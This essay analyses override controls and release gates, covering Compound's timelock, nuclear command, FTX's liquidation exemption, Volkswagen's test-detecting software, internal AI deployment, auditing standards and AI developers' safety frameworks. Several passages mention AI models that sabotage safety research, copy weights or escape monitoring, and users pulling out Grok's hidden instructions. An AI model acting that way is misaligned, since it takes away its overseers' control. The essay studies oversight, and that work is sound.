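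Leshner first estimated that the error could cost at most 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million, because most of the reward tokens were in a separate program. Users had already claimed about 168,000 COMP, or around $50 million, when The Block published *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Leshner's estimate was too low, and Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* later put the total at roughly $162 million. The money that customers had lent or borrowed was not at risk. Leshner was left to ask people to return the extra tokens.

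Within hours of the discovery, a participant using the name Arr00 filed Proposal 63 to suspend the rewards. Voters supported it by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October. The proposal would have made transactions fail and broken several outside services that relied on claiming COMP. Most voters agreed that the payments should stop, but the community had no safe way ready to stop them.

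Eight days passed between the creation of Compound's Proposal 62 and the day it took effect, but nobody caught the error in time to stop it. A delay doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time to check. Once the faulty code was running, the same delay also held up the repair.

Leshner denied that the incident cast doubt on whether such services could operate safely. The delay does help protect against theft. If one person at Compound Labs had been able to change any program immediately, a thief who stole that person's credentials might have been able to take customers' deposits as well as the rewards. But nobody had the power to suspend reward payments either, and that power would have been much less dangerous.

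### The always/never problem

Nuclear planners face the same problem with far more at stake. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Scott Sagan's view that political leaders had asked American commanders "to do the impossible". The leaders wanted forces that could destroy a huge variety of targets at a moment's notice, at any time.

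Feaver (2017) explained that measures to prevent unauthorized or mistaken use of weapons can make it harder to use them when ordered, and vice versa. Leaders can authorize lower-ranking commanders in advance to fire, so that an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing a few people in the capital. But this makes it more likely that somebody will fire without permission or in the confusion of battle. Coded locks inside the weapons reduce that danger but add the risk that the code won't arrive.

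The cockpit door was designed mainly to keep hijackers out, and Compound's timelock was designed mainly to keep malicious code from getting through quickly. Both did poorly at allowing legitimate use, because the door also shut out a captain and the timelock also blocked a repair.

Making a control stricter usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better information can reduce both. For example, a flight attendant inside the cockpit can use the camera screen to distinguish the captain from a hijacker who knows the code, which a keypad can't do.

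### When is an override worth having?

If nobody can eliminate both kinds of error, an organisation has to compare the harm each one does. Let q be the share of blocked actions that were right, B the harm from blocking a right action, and H the harm from letting a wrong one through.

With a hard stop, each blocked action costs qB on average, since the control lets nothing wrong through but also blocks everything right. If operators can override the control and always do so, the average cost is (1 − q)H instead. Allowing overrides therefore pays only if

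qB > (1 − q)H.

Equivalently, q must be greater than H/(H + B). If H is 1,000 times B, operators must be right more than 99.9% of the time, so being right 99% of the time is not nearly enough.

A second approver changes the calculation a lot. Suppose the approver passes 90% of right requests and 1% of wrong ones. Compared with a hard stop, the override has an expected benefit of 0.9qB and an expected harm of 0.01(1 − q)H. With H still at 1,000 times B, the benefit exceeds the harm if q is above about 92%.

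The table uses invented costs of £100 for blocking a right action and £100,000 for allowing a wrong one. It shows the total cost of 10,000 blocked actions, leaving out the approver's pay.

| Share of blocked actions that were right | Hard stop | Operators always override | Second approver decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £900,000 | £100,000,000 | £1,090,000 |
| 95% | £950,000 | £50,000,000 | £595,000 |
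| 99.95% | £999,500 | £500,000 | £104,950 |

The hard stop leads to the smallest losses at 90%, and the second approver does at both 95% and 99.95%. Free overrides would be ruinous at 95%. At 99.95% they beat the hard stop but are still worse than the second approver.

This depends on the approver rejecting wrong requests. If the approver passes 99% of right requests but also 50% of wrong ones, the required q rises from 92% to 99.8%, which is hardly better than having no approver. The hospital studies of double-checking suggest that such approvers are common.

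The rule also applies to the invented drug alerts discussed earlier. Of the 2,085 orders that triggered an alert, 1,990 were safe. Letting doctors dismiss every alert would be better than a hard stop only if a dangerous order did less than about 21 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That may be true for a mild interaction but almost certainly isn't for a potentially fatal one, so it makes sense to have different rules for different drugs.

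### What the rule leaves out

H is often the least certain number. If it could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 times B, the required q ranges from 99% to 99.99%, and few organisations can measure their operators' accuracy that finely. An unlikely disaster can also account for most of the average harm. Suppose the harm from a wrong action is usually 100 times B but has a 1% chance of being 100,000 times B. The average is then about 1,100 times B, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the unlikely case.

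B also varies. On most flights, a captain who can't get through the door waits a minute and almost no harm results, but on the Germanwings flight everyone on board died. A control with a low average B can therefore still need an override for the rare occasion when B is enormous. B can also grow while people wait, as it did at Compound.

The value of q also changes once an override exists. People may be more careless about what they attempt because they know they can get a refusal overridden. They also learn which explanations an approver accepts. If the approver starts to allow 10% of wrong requests instead of 1%, the required q rises from about 92% to 99.1%. A thief will study the override more carefully than anyone else, and a long record of honest requests is weak evidence that the next one is honest.

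An organisation with a hard stop may have trouble estimating q, because it knows how many actions it blocked but not how many of them would have turned out well. To estimate q, someone can review a sample of the blocked cases with help from the people whose requests the control refused.

The formula also assumes that people can't get around a hard stop. In practice they may bypass it, as some factory workers do when they disable machine guards to clear a blockage. The organisation then still suffers harm from some of the wrong actions and may have no record of them. A slightly weaker control with a recorded override can be safer than a strict one that people routinely bypass.

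Despite these gaps, the rule is useful for showing when an override is clearly a bad idea and which number would have to change to make it a good one. It is much less useful for close cases.

### Designing break-glass access

When B can occasionally be enormous and there is no time to find an approver, an organisation may want break-glass access. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass that anyone can break, though not secretly. The cockpit door's emergency code is a fairly complete example of this design and its weaknesses.

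The organisation first has to decide who may use the emergency override. The group must be just large enough that somebody is always available. Each person needs a separate login, because a shared password doesn't show who used it. The override must also work during an emergency, so it can't depend on the company's normal login system, which may be down.

A person should not hold the only veto over emergency access if their own failure could be the emergency. The pilot in the cockpit could veto the emergency code for the Airbus door, which was a sensible defense against hijackers but disastrous when the pilot was the threat. Removing the veto would help a hijacker who had learned the code. The two-person rule is better because it keeps the veto but puts a second person in the cockpit.

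People also need to know when to use the access. The Lufthansa captain understandably kept trying the ordinary code, since he thought he might have mistyped it or that the co-pilot might be busy. A rule such as "after two failed attempts, use the emergency code" would have saved some time. Training should include using the access, so that staff discover expired passwords and missing keys before an emergency.

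Emergency access should cover as little as possible and expire automatically, because access that lasts until somebody remembers to remove it gradually becomes routine. The cockpit door unlocks for five seconds and then locks again. An engineer who needs to repair one database could get access to that database for an hour, and would have to make a new request and give a new reason for any extension.

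An article in War on the Rocks argues that American nuclear launch controls secure the weapons only until crews have authenticated the president's order. After a first strike, nobody resets the launch codes or returns the keys to the safes, so the system remains ready for more launches. If this is right, protection against an unauthorised launch is weakest in the middle of a limited war, when leaders would most want to prevent escalation.

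An alert should go out immediately to someone who doesn't work for the person using the access. The door's 15-second alarm gives the pilots a chance to respond before the door opens. In a company, the alert might go to a security team that can end the access while it is still in use. Being able to act matters as much as being alerted, since nobody at Compound could stop the tokens from leaving even though everyone could see it happening.

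The last part is a review by someone other than the user, ideally within a day or two, while people still remember what happened. The reviewer should ask whether there was a real emergency, whether the user did only what the emergency required, and whether the ordinary rules should have allowed the action. If users keep giving the same reason, the organisation should fix those rules, or its log will become as hard to search as the Norwegian hospitals' was.

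Reviewing break-glass access afterwards can deter misuse and lead to punishment, but it can't undo the act. Break-glass access is therefore a poor choice for actions that are both disastrous and irreversible. Making several approvers available at short notice is usually better for these actions, even though someone may occasionally have to wait.

### Why stopping should be easier than starting

Most of the argument against overrides is about the harm done by letting a wrong action through. When the override can only stop something, that harm is often small. A worker whose sleeve is caught in a factory line may lose an arm if nobody can stop it, which is far worse than the hour's production the company loses when someone stops the line by mistake.

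Suppose a needless stop does a tenth as much harm as leaving a real fault running. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 9%. One person's concern can be enough to meet that threshold, so it makes sense to let one person stop the process and to require more people to restart it. Factory emergency stops follow this pattern. Anyone nearby can press the button, and releasing it doesn't restart the machine.

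Compound imposed a delay on stopping reward payments as well as on changing its programs. It could have let a small group suspend payments for a week, without any power to change the programs or move tokens. Voters could then have used the usual process to decide how to repair the code. Anyone who stole the power to suspend payments could have delayed rewards but couldn't have taken anything.

The designers would have had to build and test the pause in advance. Proposal 63 ran into trouble because other services relied on being able to claim COMP. An untested pause may cause damage itself, and people who fear this will hesitate to use it.

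People can also use the power to stop a system for coercion or sabotage. An employee might threaten to halt a hospital's computer system, or a competitor might bribe someone to shut down a factory in its busiest week. One remedy is to make a single person's stop expire after a few hours unless a larger group confirms it. This works only if an automatic restart is safe. If someone's arm could be inside a machine, the stop has to last until somebody has checked that the machine is clear.

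Some systems can't be stopped safely. A pilot can't switch off an aircraft at 38,000 feet, and a nurse can't turn off a ventilator while looking into a fault. A button that let any officer disable a country's nuclear missiles would reduce the risk of an unauthorised launch, but an enemy who got one officer to press it could disarm the country.

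## What changes when the developer is the party overriding?

A manager can order a repair when a factory worker disables a machine guard, and a hospital can restrict a medication cabinet's override when nurses overuse it. In both cases, someone with more power can restore the control. But nobody inside a company ranks above its leadership, which can usually change a control as well as override it.

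### The argument from root authority

The case for doubting a developer's internal controls rests on three premises.

1. A control binds a party only if someone else holds root authority over it.
2. The developer holds root authority over its internal controls. It writes the rules, signs the software updates, appoints the reviewers and decides which cases fall under the rules.
3. The leadership decides how the developer uses these powers.

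If all three are true, a developer's internal controls bind its staff but not its leaders. An engineer who wants to release an untested model has to get past the people and programs that control the release, but the chief executive can replace those people and order a change to the programs.

A developer that can change its own release and access controls is still relying on its own restraint. This extends Saltzer and Schroeder's point about O'Hara, who may be unable to open a file but able to edit the list of people who can. The controls may help a little, because changing them takes time and gives the developer a chance to reconsider, but they don't prevent the developer from overriding them.

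### How well the premises hold up

Suppose a company's charter bars the sale of any new model without a vote by the board's safety committee, and the chief executive can neither appoint nor remove the committee's members. The argument then fails for that company, because its leadership doesn't control the vote.

Such an arrangement is easy to weaken, though. A founder who owns most of the voting shares can often replace the directors. A committee that sees only management's summary of the test results is in the same position as Barings' managers in London, who relied on figures from Leeson's own office. And if the release software accepts the chief executive's instruction without a vote, the committee may learn about the release only after it is public.

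Leaders also depend on their staff to override a control, since few chief executives write release software themselves. A written rule gives an engineer a good reason to refuse an order, but the leadership needs only one qualified person to agree. If each of ten engineers would independently refuse with probability 0.8, the chance that all ten refuse is about 11%.

The law and the fear of scandal also constrain leaders, mostly through the threat of later punishment. If a leader cares only about money and would gain £10 million from an override but lose £100 million if anyone found out, the threat deters him when the chance of discovery is above 10%. People would almost certainly notice if he openly broke a published promise, but a change to a few lines of code might stay hidden for years. The threat is also weak if his company is about to fail or if he believes that nobody will get hurt.

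The developer often knows the system best, which is a good reason to give it a say. But its leadership can overrule the engineers who hold much of that knowledge, as managers did before the Challenger launch. The developer also usually earns money from a release, which may affect how it uses what it knows.

If nobody can revise a rule, its mistakes can't be fixed. The SEC eventually loosened its record-keeping rule, and an AI safety framework may need changes much sooner. Somebody must be able to amend the rule, but the leadership doesn't need the power to do so alone. A company could let its leaders tighten a rule immediately but require someone else's consent to loosen it. Similarly, Amazon's compliance mode already lets users extend a retention period but not shorten it.

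These objections weaken the conclusion but don't overturn it. Internal controls can make an override slower, more public or riskier for the leaders who order it. They prevent it only if someone the leaders can't replace or bypass holds part of the root authority.

### Five routes open to a developer

Suppose an AI developer's safety framework requires four weeks of testing before the release of any major new model. A competitor is about to launch a similar product, and the developer's leaders don't want to wait.

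| Route | What the leadership does | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the gate | Releases the model after one week of testing | A missing or late test report |
| Reclassification | Calls the model a minor update, which needs no testing | A "minor" update that can do far more than the previous model |
| Amendment | Cuts the testing period to one week | A new version of the framework, if the developer publishes it |
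| Writing an exemption into the code | Has the release software let this model through | Nothing, unless they can read the code |
| Doing the risky work before the gate applies | Puts the model to work inside the company during testing | Nothing, unless the developer reports it |

A clerk with an unpaid invoice has similar options but needs an administrator's help to change the rule. The leadership can authorise the change on its own, and doing so may be legal.

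New laws on AI discourage some of these routes more than others. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to describe their plans for managing risks and to follow them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), the laws set no minimum standard for those plans. A developer that skips the four weeks of testing in its plan may therefore break the law, while one that first changes the plan to require only one week may not. California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their plans within 30 days, but by then the model could already be on sale.

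### FTX's favourite customer

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had a control that worked on nearly everyone. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, owned a majority of FTX and 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that became the exchange's largest customer.

FTX let customers trade with borrowed money, and a program limited the losses. For example, a customer might put in $100, borrow $400 and buy $500 of bitcoin. If the bitcoin falls to $425, the customer's stake is down to $25, and the program sells the bitcoin while there is still enough to repay the loan. If nobody sells and the bitcoin falls to $350, the account is $50 short and somebody else has to bear the loss. FTX advertised this automatic selling, called liquidation, as a safety feature.

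The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator, alleged in its *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) that FTX's code prevented its liquidation program from liquidating Alameda under any conditions. A second setting let Alameda make trades it didn't have the assets to pay for. Alameda once reached its borrowing limit, and Bankman-Fried had his colleagues raise it, eventually to many tens of billions of dollars. Alameda could also withdraw what it borrowed.

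Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified that Bankman-Fried had told him a few times to make sure FTX never liquidated Alameda's account. The trial also covered a code change dated 31 July 2019, months after FTX opened. According to techyes' *Ftx alameda sam bankman fried trial gary wang testimony* (2023), the engineer Nishad Singh had titled it "OTC trades and transfers to special accounts". The change added a switch called "allow_negative".

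Singh was less discreet in a later comment in the code, which Reuters reviewed. He warned colleagues to "be extra careful not to liquidate," according to South China Morning Post's *Secret FTX software change exempted Alameda*. Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022), which carried the same investigation, reports that only a few top executives at the two companies knew about the exemption.

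FTX's written rules were quite good. An August 2021 policy at one of its affiliates required the company to keep customers' money separate from its own, and required two senior people to sign for customer accounts. The CFTC alleged that many customers had been sending their deposits to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. By mid-2022 Alameda owed FTX about $8 billion, more than FTX had ever earned. In August 2022 Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, was still saying publicly that her firm got no special treatment.

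A customer who tested the liquidation program on an ordinary account would have found it working. Requiring a second engineer to approve every change might not have helped either. The CFTC said that the executive who added the switch acted on Bankman-Fried's orders and with Wang's knowledge. The executive and Wang both worked for Bankman-Fried, who wanted the exemption, so they could easily have given the two approvals.

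A regulator's complaint contains allegations, and Wang, who had pleaded guilty, had a reason to help the prosecution. But the code supports his account, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. AP (2026) reported that in June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction, which had led to a 25-year sentence, and called the government's evidence "robust".

Bankman-Fried argued that he had believed his customers and lenders would lose nothing in the end. The court held that this didn't matter because the prosecution didn't have to prove he intended a loss, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). He was punished severely, but only after the money had gone missing.

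### Volkswagen and the car that knew it was being tested

FTX could change its own liquidation rules, but the US government set the limit that Volkswagen faced on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases in diesel exhaust. Volkswagen had no power to change that limit, and it couldn't sell a model in the United States until regulators had certified that the model complied.

Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen's engine software detected these tests using information such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold more than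 half a million diesel vehicles with such software in the United States.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. According to the statement of facts it agreed to, engineers realised in 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American emissions limit and attract enough buyers. Some engineers objected to using software to cheat on emissions tests, and the question went to a senior supervisor, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

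In 2012 exhaust parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in test mode too long. They made it better at recognising a real test, partly by checking whether the steering wheel moved. Volkswagen then installed the new version in cars that customers already owned, and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement. Only the developer could have done this so easily, because owners and dealers trusted its updates.

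Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen gave regulators technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth after the EPA and California's air regulator refused to certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

It is less clear how far up the company the knowledge went. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, resigned within days of the EPA's announcement and has denied wrongdoing. The guilty plea establishes that supervisors took part, which was enough to overrule the objections of the engineers below them.

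The Volkswagen case also shows a gap in the argument from root authority. An outside authority wrote the rule, ran the release gate and could refuse approval, yet the cars passed for years. Volkswagen controlled the cars being tested, and the tests were predictable enough that it could make the cars behave differently during them. An outsider with root authority over a rule also needs evidence the developer can't manipulate.

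### Using a model before releasing it

A release gate has no effect on what happens before release. This usually matters little for a car, because an unsold prototype can pollute only a test track and a few roads. But an AI model can do a lot of work, and possibly harm, while it is used only inside the company that made it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it publicly in 2023. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available inside the company on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public learned of it on 7 April. Anthropic then gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners, with no plan for general sale.

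Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why this period can be riskier than the release itself. Models inside the company may have access to model weights and to the systems that train and test other models. Some employees use versions without the usual safety filters, and outsiders haven't yet examined the model. Even before a product launch, a model that misbehaves, or an employee who misuses one, could sabotage safety research, copy the weights or help with a cyberattack.

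Nobody can test a model without running it, so some internal use is unavoidable. But running a model on test questions on an isolated computer is very different from letting it edit the company's code. A developer can let the model edit code while the tests are still going on, and describe the whole period as testing. Under a rule that covers only releases, this doesn't count as an override.

Companies also have a growing reason to keep good models to themselves, because selling a model that speeds up AI research helps their competitors too. If companies respond by delaying releases, controls applied at release will cover a shrinking share of what their best models do.

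SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. It is therefore no longer quite true that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", as Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025. The EU's position is less clear, although its voluntary code of practice counts a developer's own use of a model as use.

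The new duties still leave the main decisions to the developer, which writes the plan and has considerable freedom over what to report. The American laws call for reports on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A six-week period of internal use could begin and end between two reports.

One improvement would be to put a gate before internal use as well as before release. Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a report arguing that each substantially more capable or riskier model is safe when they start using it internally. Stix and colleagues propose a special board to oversee these decisions, and point out that the rules for dangerous biological agents and new chemicals already restrict what organisations may do with them internally. This gate would close the timing gap, but if the developer appoints the board, the leadership keeps its root authority.

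### Why auditors assume that managers can override

Auditors face a version of this problem at every company, because the managers who prepare the accounts also run the controls over them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets auditing standards used in many countries. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) requires auditors to treat management override as a risk in every organisation, even where they have assessed that risk as low.

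The reason resembles the argument from root authority. Managers can alter records, or override controls that seem to be working well, and auditors can't predict how they will do it. The risk also covers the accounts as a whole, because a finance director might be able to change any number, while a dishonest storekeeper can falsify only the stock figures. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions*, which explains the revision, says that override often affects several parts of the accounts at once.

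Automating the controls doesn't solve this. According to the standard, automation may reduce accidental errors, but managers can still change the amounts a program posts to the ledger, perhaps leaving little or no visible trace. The override techniques it lists include modifying a program's logic, which is roughly what FTX did for Alameda.

It also points out that when one person runs a small company and has to approve everything, employees may find it harder to steal, but the boss can override the controls more easily.

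The auditor has to carry out three kinds of check at every company, whatever its reputation:

- Entries in the accounts: The auditor asks the people who make them about anything unusual, gets evidence that the list of entries is complete, and tests some of those made at the end of the period. A director who needs another £5 million of sales may well invent them on the last day of the year.
- Estimates: The auditor compares last year's estimates with what actually happened. If there are signs of bias, such as managers repeatedly expecting too few customers to default, the auditor has to consider whether the bias points to fraud.
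- Unusual transactions: The auditor asks whether a large deal outside the company's normal business has a believable commercial purpose, or whether its purpose might be to disguise the results.

Auditors must also vary their methods unpredictably, for example by arriving at a warehouse unannounced. The American emissions tests lacked this precaution. Auditors can seek evidence from outsiders too. In one of the standard's examples, a bank replies that a company's supposed account doesn't exist. Questioning managers is unlikely to reveal their own fraud, so the standard suggests asking other employees, such as in-house lawyers and people who process odd transactions.

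The revised standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Among other changes, the IAASB removed a sentence that said auditors could accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms worried that people would expect more of them as a result. Regulators wanted the IAASB to also remove a similar passage from another standard.

Someone checking an AI developer's release gate could borrow much of this. A complete list of the models in use, including those only employees can reach, would take the place of the complete list of entries. A change to the testing rules in the week before a launch would be the equivalent of a suspicious entry on 31 December. They would also look for exemptions in the release software and ask the engineers about them without the chief executive in the room.

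Auditors can miss an override even when they know to look for one. They can't search a company's offices or seize its documents. If they suspect managers of fraud, they normally have to tell the board, and they may sometimes have to tell an outside authority or resign. They can't restore the overridden control themselves.

FTX had outside auditors as well. In 2024 the SEC charged one of them, Prager Metis, over two audits of the exchange. The SEC found that the firm hadn't understood the extra risk from FTX's relationship with Alameda. Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying the findings.

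## What does the record of AI developers' release gates show?

If the argument from root authority is right, a developer's leaders can get past its release gate whenever they want. AI developers publish many of the rules for their gates, so outsiders can see who holds which powers and compare the rules with what the companies later did.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results for each major model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. He can decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster".

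OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. This is a real check because the chief executive doesn't hold this power, but a release doesn't need the board's approval. If the directors learn of a bad decision after the launch, OpenAI can still switch off a model that customers reach over the internet, although it can't undo an attack already carried out with it.

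The framework does narrow the reclassification route. It covers "incremental updates" that turn out to be much more capable than expected, as well as some agents that only employees use. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group decides.

As with releases, the group recommends amendments to the Preparedness Framework and the chief executive decides on them. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. Material changes to that document go to the board's safety committee "for oversight", which is weaker than approval, and OpenAI has to publish them with its reasons within 30 days. When it issued the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the worst risks, but by August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

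In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader set of gates. A model must now pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before it is released to the public. The first review addresses the lack of a gate before internal use, which had worried Delaney and colleagues. But OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas the 2025 framework gave the group a part in every covered deployment. This may just be loose wording in a blog post, but if OpenAI meant it literally, the advisers have a weaker role than before.

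### Who decides elsewhere

Anthropic gives more power to people its chief executive can't easily replace. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect some of its directors. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. Some decisions to go ahead rely partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds given that competitors' models already exist. The board and the Trust must both approve those decisions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

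In April 2026, Anthropic authorised the Trust to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, so the trustees don't have to rely only on the company's own analysis (Anthropic, 2026). The August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) also covers unreleased models and has a section on the review they go through before employees use them.

The policy itself is easier to change. Under the version in force in 2025, the board had to consult the Trust before approving amendments, but the Trust could not veto them. Anthropic issued four versions in the 13 weeks from 24 February to 26 May 2026. It described the 2 April edits as minor, but later versions gave the Trust its new powers and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

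Three other big developers were vaguer about who decides in the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind left approval to "appropriate" corporate bodies and named some internal councils as examples. Meta gave the decision to senior managers after a staff review. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to make "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. None of the three frameworks gave outsiders a veto.

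In an independent review, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation SaferAI, assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, with governance as one of four main areas. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded whole companies in the summer of 2025. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. Such grades help identify missing promises, but a company could score well and still ignore its framework at launch, so the cases are better evidence of whether the gates work.

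### The review that Murati insisted on

In May 2026, the court in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, who was the company's chief technology officer until 2024. She said that chief executive Sam Altman had wrongly told her that a new model didn't need to go before the company's safety board. She made sure the board reviewed it.

If Murati is right, reclassifying the model would have kept it from reaching the board, so nobody would have had to overrule the board or argue with its findings. The gate worked only because she checked. A less senior colleague, or one who trusted Altman more, might have accepted the answer.

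Murati gave her account under oath, but it is one side of a private conversation, and she had founded a competing company by the time the court heard it. The journalist Keach Hagey had described a similar episode in 2025, but that account could also have come from Murati, so it may not be independent support. Murati's testimony also doesn't establish that Altman meant to mislead her, since he might have misunderstood what the lawyers or engineers had told him.

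The jury rejected Musk's suit, which was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jurors didn't have to decide which models needed a safety review, so their verdict doesn't settle whether Murati was right.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot, Grok, follows a set of written instructions that users don't normally see. Changing them is much easier than training a new model, but it can alter the answers given to millions of people within minutes.

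In February 2025, users asked Grok for its instructions and found that it was supposed to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's head of engineering said that an employee had added that instruction without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. It promised to publish the instructions, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

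Both cases look more like an employee getting around a control than a chief executive with root authority overriding it. By xAI's account, employees skipped the review and the leadership restored the rule. But three months after the first incident, an employee could evidently still put new instructions into use without a second person's approval. A check when Grok loads its instructions, like the one Google's Borg makes before it starts a program, would have blocked any version without a reviewer's signature.

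The evidence that the changes happened is strong, because the public saw the effects and xAI admitted the changes. The evidence about who wanted them is much weaker, because xAI investigated itself and didn't name the person responsible for the May change.

Publishing the instructions helped outsiders spot later changes but didn't prevent them. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours after another update. This time xAI blamed outdated code that ran before the model and didn't claim that anyone had evaded a review, so the harmful change may have gone through the proper channel.

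### A disputed requirement for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company launched under its "High" category for cybersecurity, which it applied as a precaution. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required.

The argument is about one table in the framework. For a model with High cyber capability, its safeguards column includes protection against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI must have this protection in place before "large-scale internal deployment", and the column lists no other condition.

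OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed, based on indirect tests, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also called the requirement's wording ambiguous.

Parts of the framework give some support to OpenAI's reading. The neighbouring column, on the dangers of High cyber capability, mentions long-range autonomy in explaining how a model might escape OpenAI's monitoring. Elsewhere, the framework lists a misalignment report as a possible response to a model that has both long-range autonomy and a High capability. OpenAI may well have been worried about the combination. But a reader checking what OpenAI had promised would naturally look in the safeguards column, where the promise is not limited to that combination.

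OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the table before the launch. Instead, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its own ambiguous rule meant. Outsiders can't establish from the text what the drafters intended, so they can't tell whether this was reclassification or just careless drafting.

The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published rules with OpenAI's published account of the model. The complaint was possible because both were public and detailed enough to compare, so a company with vaguer rules or a shorter safety report would have been harder to accuse. If the complaint is right, OpenAI may have broken California's law as well as its own promise. OpenAI maintains that it complied.

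### Anthropic amends its policy

Anthropic's log of changes to its policy shows more clearly how a developer uses amendment. In October 2024 the company admitted several small lapses under the first version. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and other tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the deadline to six months.

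Anthropic reported the lapses itself and judged that none of this had made its models noticeably more dangerous. Three days is a trivial delay, and rushed tests may be worse than late ones. But the company missed a deadline, decided the miss was harmless and then loosened the deadline, and a developer could handle a serious lapse the same way.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made a second amendment, editing a footnote about the security standard it was preparing for its next models. The standard already didn't have to stop highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. The new footnote extended this exemption to every insider working for a state and to sophisticated insiders without state backing. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under that standard eight days later.

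Anthropic called this a minor revision. The company might have met the old standard anyway, and no security team can stop every skilled insider. But Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it, and an auditor would scrutinize a change made then. Outsiders could see the change only because Anthropic published both versions.

The biggest amendment to Anthropic's safety pledge was version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop work on such a model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

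Anthropic said it had hoped other developers would adopt similar policies, which might then become industry standards or laws, but this had happened only in part. AI was advancing quickly, and there was no consensus in Washington on how to regulate it. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company stopped alone, less careful ones might take the lead.

The argument has some force, but if three developers have the same exception and one of them releases a dangerous model, the other two are free to follow. The least cautious company then sets the standard for all three. OpenAI's framework had included an exception triggered by competitors' releases since April 2025, with tighter conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparable model without them, announces the change, stays more protective than that competitor, and judges that relaxing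 them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on and made it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. He also gave the company credit for announcing the change before it needed to use it. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version inside Anthropic, thought the specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious goals would work better.

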